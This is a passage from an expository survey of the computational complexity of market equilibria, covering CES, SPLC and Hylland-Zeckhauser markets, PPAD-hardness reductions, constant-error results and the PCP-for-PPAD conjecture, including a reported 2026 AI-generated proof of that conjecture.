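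**CES utilities with ρ from −1 up to 0** therefore violate weak gross substitutes, but they still have a convex program. Codenotti, McCune and colleagues, in *Market Equilibrium for CES Exchange Economies*, obtained it by using the square roots of the prices as variables. Suppose the farmer and the baker both have ρ = −1 and equal weights, and let a and b be the square roots of the prices of apples and bread. The farmer's income is a², of which a fraction a/(a + b) goes on apples, and the baker spends the same fraction of b². Apples are not in excess demand if

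(a² + b²)/(a + b) ≤ a.

The left side is a convex function of a and b, and the right side is linear, so if two pairs (a, b) satisfy the condition, every pair between them does too. The same holds for bread. The equilibria therefore cannot be isolated from one another, and convex optimisation finds one to any accuracy in time polynomial in the number of digits required. For other values of ρ, the argument requires the exponent −2ρ/(1 − ρ) to be at most 1, which holds only if ρ ≥ −1. At ρ = −3, the exponent is 1.5.

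**SPLC utilities with a constant number of goods** are easy because the possible prices divide into polynomially many regions, and within each region, each trader's order of purchases and last affordable piece stay the same. The order changes only where two pieces of the utility functions offer equal bang per buck, and the last affordable piece changes only where the trader's income exactly covers the pieces before it. Each of these borders is a hyperplane in the space of prices. With three goods, the relative prices form a plane, which 1,000 lines divide into at most 500,501 regions. Devanur and Kannan's algorithm solves a linear program in each region, and Deligkas and colleagues list it among the exact methods. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of goods.

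### When a higher price raises demand

In an example market, a farmer owns one crate of apples and a baker owns one crate of bread, and each wants a limited amount of the other's good more than their own. The farmer gets a utility of 1 per crate of apples, 2 per crate for the first third of a crate of bread, and nothing from more bread. The baker has the same preferences with apples and bread swapped. If both goods cost 1 per crate, each trader buys a third of a crate from the other and keeps two thirds of their own, so the market clears.

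If the price of apples rises to 1.2, the baker still buys a third of a crate, because apples give 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67 utility per unit of money, compared with 1 for bread. The farmer now earns 1.2, pays 1/3 for bread as before and has 0.867 left, enough to keep 0.722 crates of apples. Total demand for apples rises to 1.056 crates, even though they cost more. For any apple price p between 1/2 and 2, the excess demand for apples is (1 − 1/p)/3, which increases with p.

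The price would therefore move away from 1 after any small disturbance. At p = 2 the baker is indifferent between apples and bread, and the market clears if the baker buys a sixth of a crate of apples. By symmetry it also clears at p = 1/2, so the market has three isolated equilibria.

Chen and colleagues call a market non-monotone at a vector of positive prices if the excess demand for some good G has these properties:

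- It is a continuous function of the prices nearby, and its derivative with respect to G's own price is also continuous there.
- It is at least zero at the given prices.
- Its derivative with respect to G's own price is positive at the given prices.

A market with weak gross substitutes cannot be non-monotone. Let z be the excess demand for G at price p, and let z′ be the excess demand after the price rises to p′. The demand for the other goods does not fall, and the values of all excess demands add up to zero, so p′z′ is at most pz. If z is at least zero, z′ therefore cannot exceed z. Some markets have neither property, because non-monotonicity concerns only the good whose price changes, while weak gross substitutes concerns the others.

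### The theorem on non-monotone utilities

Let U be a countable family of utility functions that satisfies these conditions:

- Every function in U is continuous, quasi-concave and locally non-satiated, meaning that an arbitrarily small change to any bundle can improve it.
- U contains a strictly increasing function of one good.
- Some market of traders with rational endowments and utilities from U, who may choose the units in which they measure goods, is non-monotone at a vector of rational prices.
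- An algorithm can compute the excess demand for G at those prices to within γ in time polynomial in 1/γ.

Chen and colleagues proved that it is then PPAD-hard to find an approximate equilibrium of a market in which each trader has either a linear utility or one from U. The hardness holds for markets with a strongly connected economy graph, which guarantees that an equilibrium exists, and for an inverse-polynomial error ε. No good's demand may exceed its supply by more than a fraction ε, but a good may be left over.

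The farmer and baker's market satisfies the conditions, so SPLC markets are PPAD-hard even if each trader's utility from each good is either linear throughout or linear up to a threshold and flat after that. This proves the earlier hardness result for SPLC utilities without the earlier proof's reduction from sparse two-player games.

### Amplifying a small price difference

The proof starts from a polymatrix game with n players and two actions per player, for which finding an equilibrium with error 1/n is PPAD-hard. Each player has one input good and one output good for each action. The price of an output good encodes the probability x of its action as 1 − β + 2βx, where β = 1/n. Small traders own output goods in amounts proportional to the payoffs, and each wants a single input good. The money spent on an input good is therefore a constant plus 2β times the expected payoff of its action.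 Other traders make this constant the same for both actions.

If one action earns at least 1/n more than the other, its input good receives more money. Regulating traders like those in the SPLC proof keep the prices of the two input goods within a narrow range, and the extra money pushes those prices to one end of the range. To finish the reduction, the prices of the output goods must then move to the corresponding end of their own range, which gives the better action probability 1.

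The output range is much wider than the input range. Input prices may differ from 1 by only about n⁻⁵, because a larger difference would change how much the arriving money buys and hide the payoff gap. Output prices must vary by 1/n for the payoffs to be visible. Chen and colleagues therefore link the input and output pairs by a chain of other pairs of goods, in which the price range doubles at each step. For n = 16, the range grows from 2⁻²⁰ to 2⁻⁴ in 16 steps.

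Non-monotone markets make the doubling possible. Suppose one pair of goods costs 1.01 and 0.99, and the next pair costs 1 + x and 1 − x. Traders who own a total of 100 units of the first good in the earlier pair spend their whole income of 101 on the first good in the next pair, so they demand 101/(1 + x) units. Other traders sell 100 units of that good to buy from the pair after it. Supply equals demand only at x = 0.01. So far, the chain only copies the price difference.

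We add a copy of the farmer and baker's market for the next pair, with 150 units of each good. This copy's excess demand for the first good is exactly 100x/(1 + x), which cancels the effect of x on the other buyers. The remaining excess demand is 1/(1 + x), or about one unit, however far the price has already risen. The price keeps rising until it reaches 1.02, where the regulating traders for this pair become willing to sell. If the previous prices were 0.99 and 1.01, the next pair would move to the opposite end of its range. The chain thus acts as a comparison gate, turning a slight advantage for either side into a full one.

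The cancellation does not have to be exact, so any non-monotone market can replace the farmer and baker's market after rescaling. The theorem uses traders with linear utilities only to regulate prices. Chen and colleagues left open whether hardness holds without these traders for every non-monotone family.

### CES markets below ρ = −1

The complexity of CES markets with ρ < −1 had long been open. The hardness of Leontief markets carries over to CES markets only if ρ falls as the market grows, and in general the equilibria of CES markets need not approach an equilibrium of the limiting Leontief market, which may not have one. One reason to think the problem might be easy was that Codenotti and colleagues had found a polynomial-time test, for every ρ, of whether a CES market has an equilibrium, whereas this is NP-hard to decide for Leontief and SPLC markets.

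Steven Gjerstad had shown in 1996 that two traders are enough for a non-monotone CES market when ρ < −1. Trader 1 owns one unit of good 1 and trader 2 one unit of good 2, and each puts a weight α > 1 on their own good and a weight of 1 on the other. With r = −ρ and a = α^(1/(1+r)), the market has three equilibria if

a > (r + 1)/(r − 1).

For ρ = −3, the threshold is 2. Setting a = 2.5, which means α ≈ 39, gives three equilibria. One has equal prices. In another, good 1 costs 16 times as much as good 2, and trader 1 keeps 20/21 of good 1 and buys 16/21 of good 2, leaving the rest to trader 2. The third swaps the roles of the two goods and the two traders.

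The weight α must exceed 16 for ρ = −3 and about 600 for ρ = −1.1. This threshold grows without limit as ρ approaches −1, where the easy range begins, and at ρ = −1 no weight is large enough. For ρ from −1 up to 0, the convex program rules out isolated equilibria.

Since linear traders are not available in a CES market, Chen and colleagues rebuilt the chain using only copies of this two-trader market, with a suitable weight. Let the prices in one copy be 1 + y and 1 − y and in the next 1 + x and 1 − x. The market clears only if

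f(x) = λ(x − y),

where f(x) is the traders' excess spending on good 1 within a copy and λ is the slope of f at 0. Between the equilibrium at 0 and the one at some θ > 0, f is positive, so x must be larger than y. A small positive difference therefore grows from copy to copy and stops near θ, and a negative one moves towards −θ. These two values represent probabilities 1 and 0. A chain of n⁷ copies is long enough, and a trader with n⁴ units of each input good keeps the input prices nearly equal.

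Finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete for every fixed rational ρ < −1. The problem is hard for inverse-polynomial error even if every trader wants only one or two goods.

The one-sided error matters for membership in PPAD because it guarantees that short approximate solutions exist. If the definition also limits how much of each good may be left over, the prices may be too extreme to write down. Chen and colleagues give a market for ρ = −2 in which, with 20 goods, any prices that clear every good to within half its supply have a highest price more than 2 to the power 7.7 billion times the lowest.

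### Hylland-Zeckhauser markets

A constraint on bundles can make a market hard even if all utilities are linear. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a market for assigning N indivisible goods, such as dormitory rooms, to N people. Each person gets one unit of artificial money and uses it to buy probabilities of receiving the goods. Each person's probabilities must add up to exactly 1. A lottery then assigns one good to each person according to these probabilities.

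A buyer now has to satisfy two constraints, and may combine an expensive good with a cheap one to do so. Suppose a buyer values a room in the old building at 0.5, a room in the new building at 1 and every other room at 0. If a new room costs 1.6 and an old room 0.2, the buyer's best bundle is an old room with probability 0.43 and a new one with probability 0.57. If the price of the old room rises to 0.4, the buyer can afford less of the new room and takes the old one with probability 0.5, so the higher price increases demand for the old room.

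If each buyer assigns only two different values to the goods, a higher price never makes a buyer want more of the same good. Subtracting the lower value and rescaling turns the two values into 0 and 1. The buyer then spends money only on the cheapest of the goods with value 1 and fills the rest of the bundle with a free good. Vazirani and Yannakakis gave a strongly polynomial algorithm for this case that raises prices step by step. With four values per buyer, Xi Chen, Thomas Chen, Binghui Peng and Yannakakis proved in 2022 that finding an equilibrium with inverse-polynomial error is PPAD-hard.

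In October 2026, Panageas, Shein, Taherijam and Vazirani settled the case of three values in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models*. For every fixed rational a between 0 and 1, finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete even if every buyer values each good at 0, a or 1. Here a buyer may overspend by an amount of order 1/N and fall short of the best affordable utility by the same amount. If the PCP for PPAD conjecture holds, the problem is also hard for constant error.

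The reduction starts from threshold games on a directed graph. Each vertex has a value between 0 and 1. This value must be close to 0 if the values of the vertex's predecessors add up to clearly more than 1/2, and close to 1 if they add up to clearly less. Each vertex v has three groups of goods whose prices stay in the proportion a² : a : 1. For a = 1/2, these prices are just below 1, 2 and 4, and a small variation in them encodes the value of v.

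For each edge from u to v, a constant number of buyers value the cheapest goods of u at a and the most expensive goods of v at 1. They behave like the buyer who mixes old and new rooms. If the value of u is high, its cheap goods cost slightly more, so these buyers spend more on them and less on the goods of v. Their total spending on the goods of v falls from about 3 to about 1 as the value of u rises from 0 to 1. Prices at v then fall far enough to attract other buyers, which gives v a low value, as the threshold game requires.

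### Easy and hard markets

The table lists the classes by model. "Any accuracy" means the running time is polynomial in the number of correct digits, and the hardness results are for inverse-polynomial error.

| Utility class | Model | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak gross substitutes | Exchange | Approximate equilibrium in polynomial time | Garg and colleagues |
| Linear | Exchange | Exact equilibrium in polynomial time | *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Linear Exchange Markets* |
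| Cobb-Douglas | Exchange | Exact equilibrium in polynomial time | *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* |
| CES, −1 ≤ ρ < 0 | Exchange | Polynomial time, any accuracy | Codenotti and colleagues |
| CES, fixed ρ < −1 | Exchange | PPAD-complete | Chen and colleagues |
| Linear together with a non-monotone family | Exchange | PPAD-hard | Chen and colleagues |
| Leontief | Exchange | PPAD-hard | Huang and Teng |
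| Leontief | Fisher | Polynomial time, any accuracy | Ye |
| SPLC, constant number of goods | Exchange and Fisher | Exact equilibrium in polynomial time | Deligkas and colleagues |
| SPLC | Exchange and Fisher | PPAD-complete | Vazirani and Yannakakis |
| Linear, two values per buyer | Hylland-Zeckhauser | Exact equilibrium in polynomial time | *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* |
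| Linear, common values 0, a and 1 | Hylland-Zeckhauser | PPAD-complete | *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* |

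## Constant errors, and errors by a fraction of the participants

The first hardness proof for SPLC exchange markets allows a clearing error of n⁻¹³, where n is the number of goods, or 10⁻²⁶ for 100 goods. The proof leaves open whether a fast algorithm could balance supply and demand to within 1%, which would be accurate enough for most practical purposes.

### Markets that clear to within a few per cent

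Rubinstein's work on generalized circuits gave the first hardness result for a constant clearing error in exchange markets. Nobody has computed the constant, which Deligkas and colleagues describe as extremely small. An algorithm that cleared every market to within 1% would not contradict the result. The first such result for Fisher markets came in 2024, when Deligkas and colleagues proved that finding an equilibrium of an SPLC Fisher market is PPAD-complete for every constant clearing error below 1/11, about 9% of supply. The usual translation, which gives each buyer the same share of every good, extends the bound to exchange markets. Deligkas and colleagues later raised it to 1/9 in their paper on approximately optimal bundles.

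The 1/11 proof starts from Pure-Circuit, whose wires carry 0, 1 or ⊥, with NOT, NAND and PURIFY gates. The market has one good for each wire, plus a reference good. One buyer has 1 unit of money and wants only the reference good. The other buyers together have far less money, so the reference good costs about 1 whatever they do. If the permitted clearing error is 2%, its price p lies between 0.98 and 1.03.

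Two other prices serve as thresholds. The high price is H = s·p, where s is very small, and the low price is L = s·H/a, where a is very large, so L is practically zero. A wire has the value 1 if its good costs at least H, 0 if it costs at most L, and ⊥ otherwise.

### A NOT gate made of two buyers

In the market of Deligkas and colleagues, a NOT gate with input u and output v uses two buyers, and each gate that has a good as its input buys about t units of it. For example, with a clearing error of 2%, let t = 0.4 and measure money in units of s, so that H lies between 0.98 and 1.03.

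The gate buyer has 0.392 units of money and gets a utility of a per unit from the first 0.4 units of u, s per unit from v and 1 per unit from the reference good. This buyer's preferences change at the thresholds L and H. When v costs H, it is exactly as good value as the reference good, and when it costs L, it is exactly as good value as u at price H. At prices between L and H, the buyer therefore buys u first and spends any remaining money on v. If v costs more than H, the buyer spends the remaining money on the reference good.

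An auxiliary buyer always purchases 0.17 units of v. Up to two other gates use v as their input and buy at most 0.4 units each, and further auxiliary buyers make up the amount if there are fewer than two. Without the gate buyer, the demand for v is therefore at most 0.8 + 0.17 = 0.97 units, which is less than the 0.98 needed to clear the market. This has three consequences:

- **The price of v never exceeds H.** Above H the gate buyer would purchase none of it, and too much would remain unsold.
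- **If u costs H, v costs at most L.** The gate buyer needs at least 0.4 × 0.98 = 0.392 units of money for u, which is the whole budget. If v cost more than L, nobody would buy the missing units.
- **If u costs at most L, v costs H.** The gate buyer has almost all the money left. If v cost less than H, this would buy at least 0.392/1.03 ≈ 0.38 units of v. Two NOT gates that use v would buy at least 0.38 units each, so total demand would be at least 1.31, far above 1.02.

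The gadget therefore turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. For NAND, the gate buyer can have twice as much money and want 0.4 units of each of two inputs, leaving money for v unless both inputs are expensive.

Deligkas and colleagues build PURIFY from two chains of NOT gates with different parameters. In the example, each chain copies a bit with two NOT gates in a row, and the chains need to differ only in the budget of the first gate's buyer, which is 0.2 in chain A and 0.392 in chain B. If the input good costs 0.5 or more, the buyer in chain A spends everything on it, so the next good costs at most L and the chain outputs 1. If the input good costs 0.5 or less, the buyer in chain B spends at most 0.2 on it and can buy at least 0.18 units of the next good. Demand for that next good would be at least 1.13 if it cost less than H, so it costs H and the chain outputs 0. So at every input price at least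 one chain outputs a definite bit, and both chains copy an input that is already 0 or 1.

The example also suggests why such a construction stops working at an error of about 10%. Suppose the reference good always costs exactly 1. At an input price halfway to H, the gate buyer in chain B can add only t/2 units to the demand for the next good. This must raise demand from below 1 − ε to above 1 + ε, so t/2 must exceed 2ε. The gates that use a good may already buy 2t units of it, so 2t must be below 1 − ε. Together these give 8ε < 1 − ε, or ε < 1/9.

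Earlier reductions to SPLC markets needed a price-regulating market, because prices encoded probabilities and traders compared sums of prices. In this construction, a price has to be meaningful only at the two ends of its range. The reference good keeps the price from rising above H, and the price can safely fall to almost zero. When Deligkas and colleagues presented the work in 2024, nobody had found an algorithm that reaches some larger constant error, and they listed finding one as an open question.

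### Buyers who make small mistakes

These gadgets require every buyer to purchase an exactly optimal bundle. If buyers instead accept a (1 − δ)-optimal bundle with δ = 1/2, a polynomial-time algorithm exists even when every good must clear exactly. Deligkas and colleagues credit it to Garg and others, who proved in 2026 that the allocation with the largest product of utilities gives every buyer such a bundle at suitable prices. Convex optimisation finds that allocation.

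For small constant δ, the difficulty is that many small mistakes can add up. Suppose 10,000 buyers have 1 unit of money each and tolerate a loss of 1%. Each can spend about 0.01 on goods that are useless to them, for a total of 100. If all this money goes to the goods of a few gadgets, those gadgets stop working, even though every buyer has a nearly optimal bundle. *Hardness of Approximate Hylland-Zeckhauser Equilibria* (Braverman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as buying goods in order to burn them. It lets the participants remove a small fraction of all goods from a market with little loss to anyone.

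The wasted money can disrupt only a limited share of the gadgets, so a solution of the market still gives values that satisfy most of the circuit's gates. A hardness proof for constant δ therefore needs a circuit problem that stays hard even when a small fraction of the gates may fail.

Deligkas and colleagues proved PPAD-hardness for two variants without any unproved assumption. In the first, δ is inverse-polynomial, such as 10⁻⁶ in the example, so the buyers can waste only about 0.01 units of money altogether, which is too little to disrupt any gadget. In the second, which is hard for some constant δ, buyers may not spend money on goods that are worthless to them, so they cannot send it to distant parts of the market.

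### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The (ε, δ)-generalized circuit problem is to find values for the wires that satisfy at least a fraction 1 − δ of the gates to within ε. The other gates may have any output, so with 1,000 gates and δ = 0.02, 20 gates may fail completely. In 2015, Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured that this problem is PPAD-hard for some positive constants ε and δ. They named the conjecture after the PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which implies that for some satisfiable formulas, it is NP-hard even to satisfy nearly all the clauses.

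The conjecture is plausible only if the circuit's cycles are tightly interwoven. In a single loop of 1,000 gates, an algorithm could ignore one gate, choose its output freely and evaluate the other 999 in order. Many papers therefore state the conjecture for circuits with fan-out two, in which each wire is an input to at most two gates. A failed gate then directly disturbs at most two others. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) uses a version with only constant, copy, scaling, addition, subtraction and comparison gates.

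The corresponding notion for games is a weak Nash equilibrium. In an (ε, δ)-weak Nash equilibrium, at least a fraction 1 − δ of the players cannot gain more than ε by switching strategies, and the others may play any strategy. Babichenko and colleagues proved that if the conjecture holds, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constants ε and δ, even in polymatrix games where each player has two actions and at most three neighbours. The proof works because each gate needs only a constant number of players. If a gate takes five players, for example, 1% of the players can spoil at most 5% of the gates. Conversely, hardness of weak equilibria in polymatrix games would prove the conjecture.

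Babichenko and colleagues wanted to use the conjecture for two-player games, but Rubinstein's quasi-polynomial bound does not depend on it. He also proved, without any assumption, that finding a weak equilibrium is PPAD-hard for some constants in games with many players and two actions each, if the games can be given by a compact description instead of a payoff table. The conjecture would extend this result to games in which each player interacts with only a few others.

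For all constants ε and δ below 1, finding an (ε, δ)-weak equilibrium takes quasi-polynomial time under PPAD-ETH if the fixed number of players is large enough. The problem can therefore be hard even if most players may gain more than ε by switching strategies. This follows from the filtering construction in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*, whose proof uses only the players' average gain from switching. For example, if half the players can gain up to 1 and the rest at most 0.9, the average gain is at most 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95. With enough rounds and players, the average gain would exceed 0.95 if the translation back to the original game failed, so the translation must succeed.

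### Markets that are as hard as the conjecture

Deligkas and colleagues used the conjecture to prove that, for some constant δ, finding an equilibrium of a Fisher market with (1 − δ)-optimal bundles is PPAD-hard. In the markets used in the proof, all buyers have the same budget, and each buyer's utility from each good rises linearly and may stop rising at some limit. With equal budgets, no buyer prefers another's bundle in an exact equilibrium, since they could have bought it. Economists have therefore proposed such equilibria as a fair way to divide goods, under the name "competitive equilibrium from equal incomes". The problem remains PPAD-hard even if each good may also have a clearing error of any constant below 1/9.

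A conditional theorem like this leaves open whether a direct proof could avoid the conjecture, as Rubinstein's did for two-player games. Deligkas and colleagues addressed this by proving the converse, that the conjecture is true if finding equilibria with (1 − δ)-optimal bundles is PPAD-hard for some constant δ in a broad class of Fisher markets that includes those of their reduction. Any proof of hardness at constant δ for these markets would therefore also prove the conjecture.

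The equivalence is surprising because the market problem requires every good to clear and every buyer to get a nearly optimal bundle. The burning of goods helps to explain the equivalence. If a small fraction of the goods in a market do not clear, the buyers can share the surplus so that each loses only a little, which turns a few large errors into many small ones. The hardness of finding weak equilibria of polymatrix games was already known to be equivalent to the conjecture, but the definition of a weak equilibrium allows some players to play far from a best response.

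Hylland-Zeckhauser markets need a separate proof, because a Fisher market cannot require each buyer's probabilities to add up to 1. Braverman and colleagues reduced the (ε, δ)-generalized circuit problem, for any positive constants ε and δ, to finding a Hylland-Zeckhauser equilibrium with some constant error ε′. In such an equilibrium, each buyer may overspend by up to ε′ and get up to ε′ less utility than the best they can afford, where budgets are 1 and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, finding such an equilibrium is therefore PPAD-hard. They also proved hardness at constant error without the conjecture, if no buyer buys a good that costs money and has no value to them, as when students consider only the schools in their neighbourhood.

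*Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* extends the conditional result to markets in which every buyer values each good at 0, a or 1, for any fixed a between 0 and 1. Its proof tracks how much money buyers spend on goods other than their intended ones. The price at a vertex of the threshold game encodes the right value if little of this money reaches that vertex or any other within two edges. Each vertex has a bounded number of neighbours, so money misspent at one vertex affects only a bounded number of vertices.

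Yan and Liu found a polynomial-time algorithm for Hylland-Zeckhauser markets with an error of 1/e, about 0.37. When the values are 0, a and 1, the same method gives an error of a(1 − a), which is 1/4 for a = 1/2. Under the conjecture, the problem is hard for errors up to some unknown constant, which is smaller than these errors.

### The proof announced in 2026

OpenAI announced a proof of the conjecture in *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: A quasilinear reduction*, a manuscript that an internal model generated. The manuscript is part of a collection that OpenAI introduced on 6 October 2026 in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website, lists it under theoretical computer science.

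Some results in the collection come with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs from the collection and repaired fourteen. The papers on games and markets that refer to the PCP-for-PPAD proof do not cite a Lean version of it.

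If the proof is correct, it removes the condition from several theorems, because the versions of the conjecture they use are equivalent. Deligkas and colleagues proved the equivalence of the generalized-circuit version and a version based on Pure-Circuit in which every wire is the input of exactly one gate. If one version holds for some positive δ, so does the other, but the values of δ may differ.

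Two of these theorems concern games that continue over time. In a Markov game, the players' actions determine both their payoffs and the next state of the game. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action for all players, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Such equilibria are easy to find in ordinary games. But in 2023, Park and colleagues and Daskalakis and colleagues showed that the conjecture implies hardness at constant error for certain Markov games, when the mediator's draw may depend only on the current state. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves a similar conditional result when a single player controls the state.

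| Problem | PPAD-hard without the conjecture | PPAD-hard if the 2026 proof is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Polymatrix games, two actions, at most three neighbours | Constant ε, if all players must be near a best response | Constant ε, even if a small constant fraction of players may fail |
| SPLC Fisher markets with (1 − δ)-optimal bundles | Inverse-polynomial δ, or constant δ if buyers cannot spend on worthless goods | Constant δ |
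| Hylland-Zeckhauser markets | Inverse-polynomial error, or constant error if buyers cannot spend on worthless goods | Constant error, even with only the values 0, a and 1 |
| Coarse correlated equilibria of Markov games with a single controller | Inverse-polynomial error | Constant error |

A correct proof would also establish the hardness of a course allocation problem, which Babichenko and colleagues had shown to be hard if the conjecture holds. The problem is to find prices and student budgets that nearly clear the market while keeping the budgets close to equal. The proof would also make the conditional theorem in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* unconditional.

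The word "quasilinear" in the title means that the reduction turns an END-OF-LINE instance of size n into a circuit whose size is n times at most a power of log n. Under PPAD-ETH, solving END-OF-LINE takes time close to 2ⁿ. If the circuit had size m = n², the lower bound on the running time for the circuit problem would be only about 2^√m, but a quasilinear reduction keeps it close to 2ᵐ. Golowich needs this stronger bound for the result on two-player games, which would then rest on PPAD-ETH alone.

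### How many gates may fail

Nobody has yet proved hardness for an explicit value of δ, but Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos found upper limits on how large it can be. For all constants ε > 0 and δ > 1/5, they gave a polynomial-time algorithm for the (ε, δ)-generalized circuit problem. The algorithm computes two assignments and keeps the better one.

Let N₂ be the number of gates whose output depends on two other wires with variable values, and let N₁ be the number of remaining gates, excluding those with constant output. The simpler assignment gives each constant gate its prescribed value and sets every other wire to 0. This satisfies every gate counted in N₂ (for example, 0 + 0 = 0), so at most N₁ gates fail.

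The other assignment ignores some gates to break up the circuit's cycles. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos show that ignoring N₂/4 gates, plus an arbitrarily small fraction of the total, leaves only bounded-size groups of mutually dependent gates. The algorithm solves these groups in order, each by exhaustive search, so only the ignored gates fail.

If 800 of 1,000 gates depend on two wires and 200 on one, either assignment fails on about 200 gates. If 600 depend on two wires and 400 on one, the second assignment fails on only about 150. In general, if N₂ gates depend on two wires and N₁ on one, then 4(N₂/4) + N₁ is at most the total number of gates, so the smaller of N₂/4 and N₁ is at most a fifth of the total.

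For Pure-Circuit instances in which every wire is the input of exactly one gate, the limit is 1/8. A gate with two inputs has one more input than outputs, and a PURIFY gate has one more output than inputs, so there are equally many of both. At most half of the gates therefore have two inputs, and ignoring a quarter of these, which is at most 1/8 of all gates, is enough.

The same method works for graphical games in which each player has a constant number of actions and at most two others affect their payoff. It finds strategies in which at least about three quarters of the players are at or very near a best response. In polymatrix games of this kind, those players use only exact best responses. But breaking up cycles cannot on its own handle every δ, since some graphs with at most two incoming edges per vertex split into small groups only after more than 8% of the vertices are deleted.
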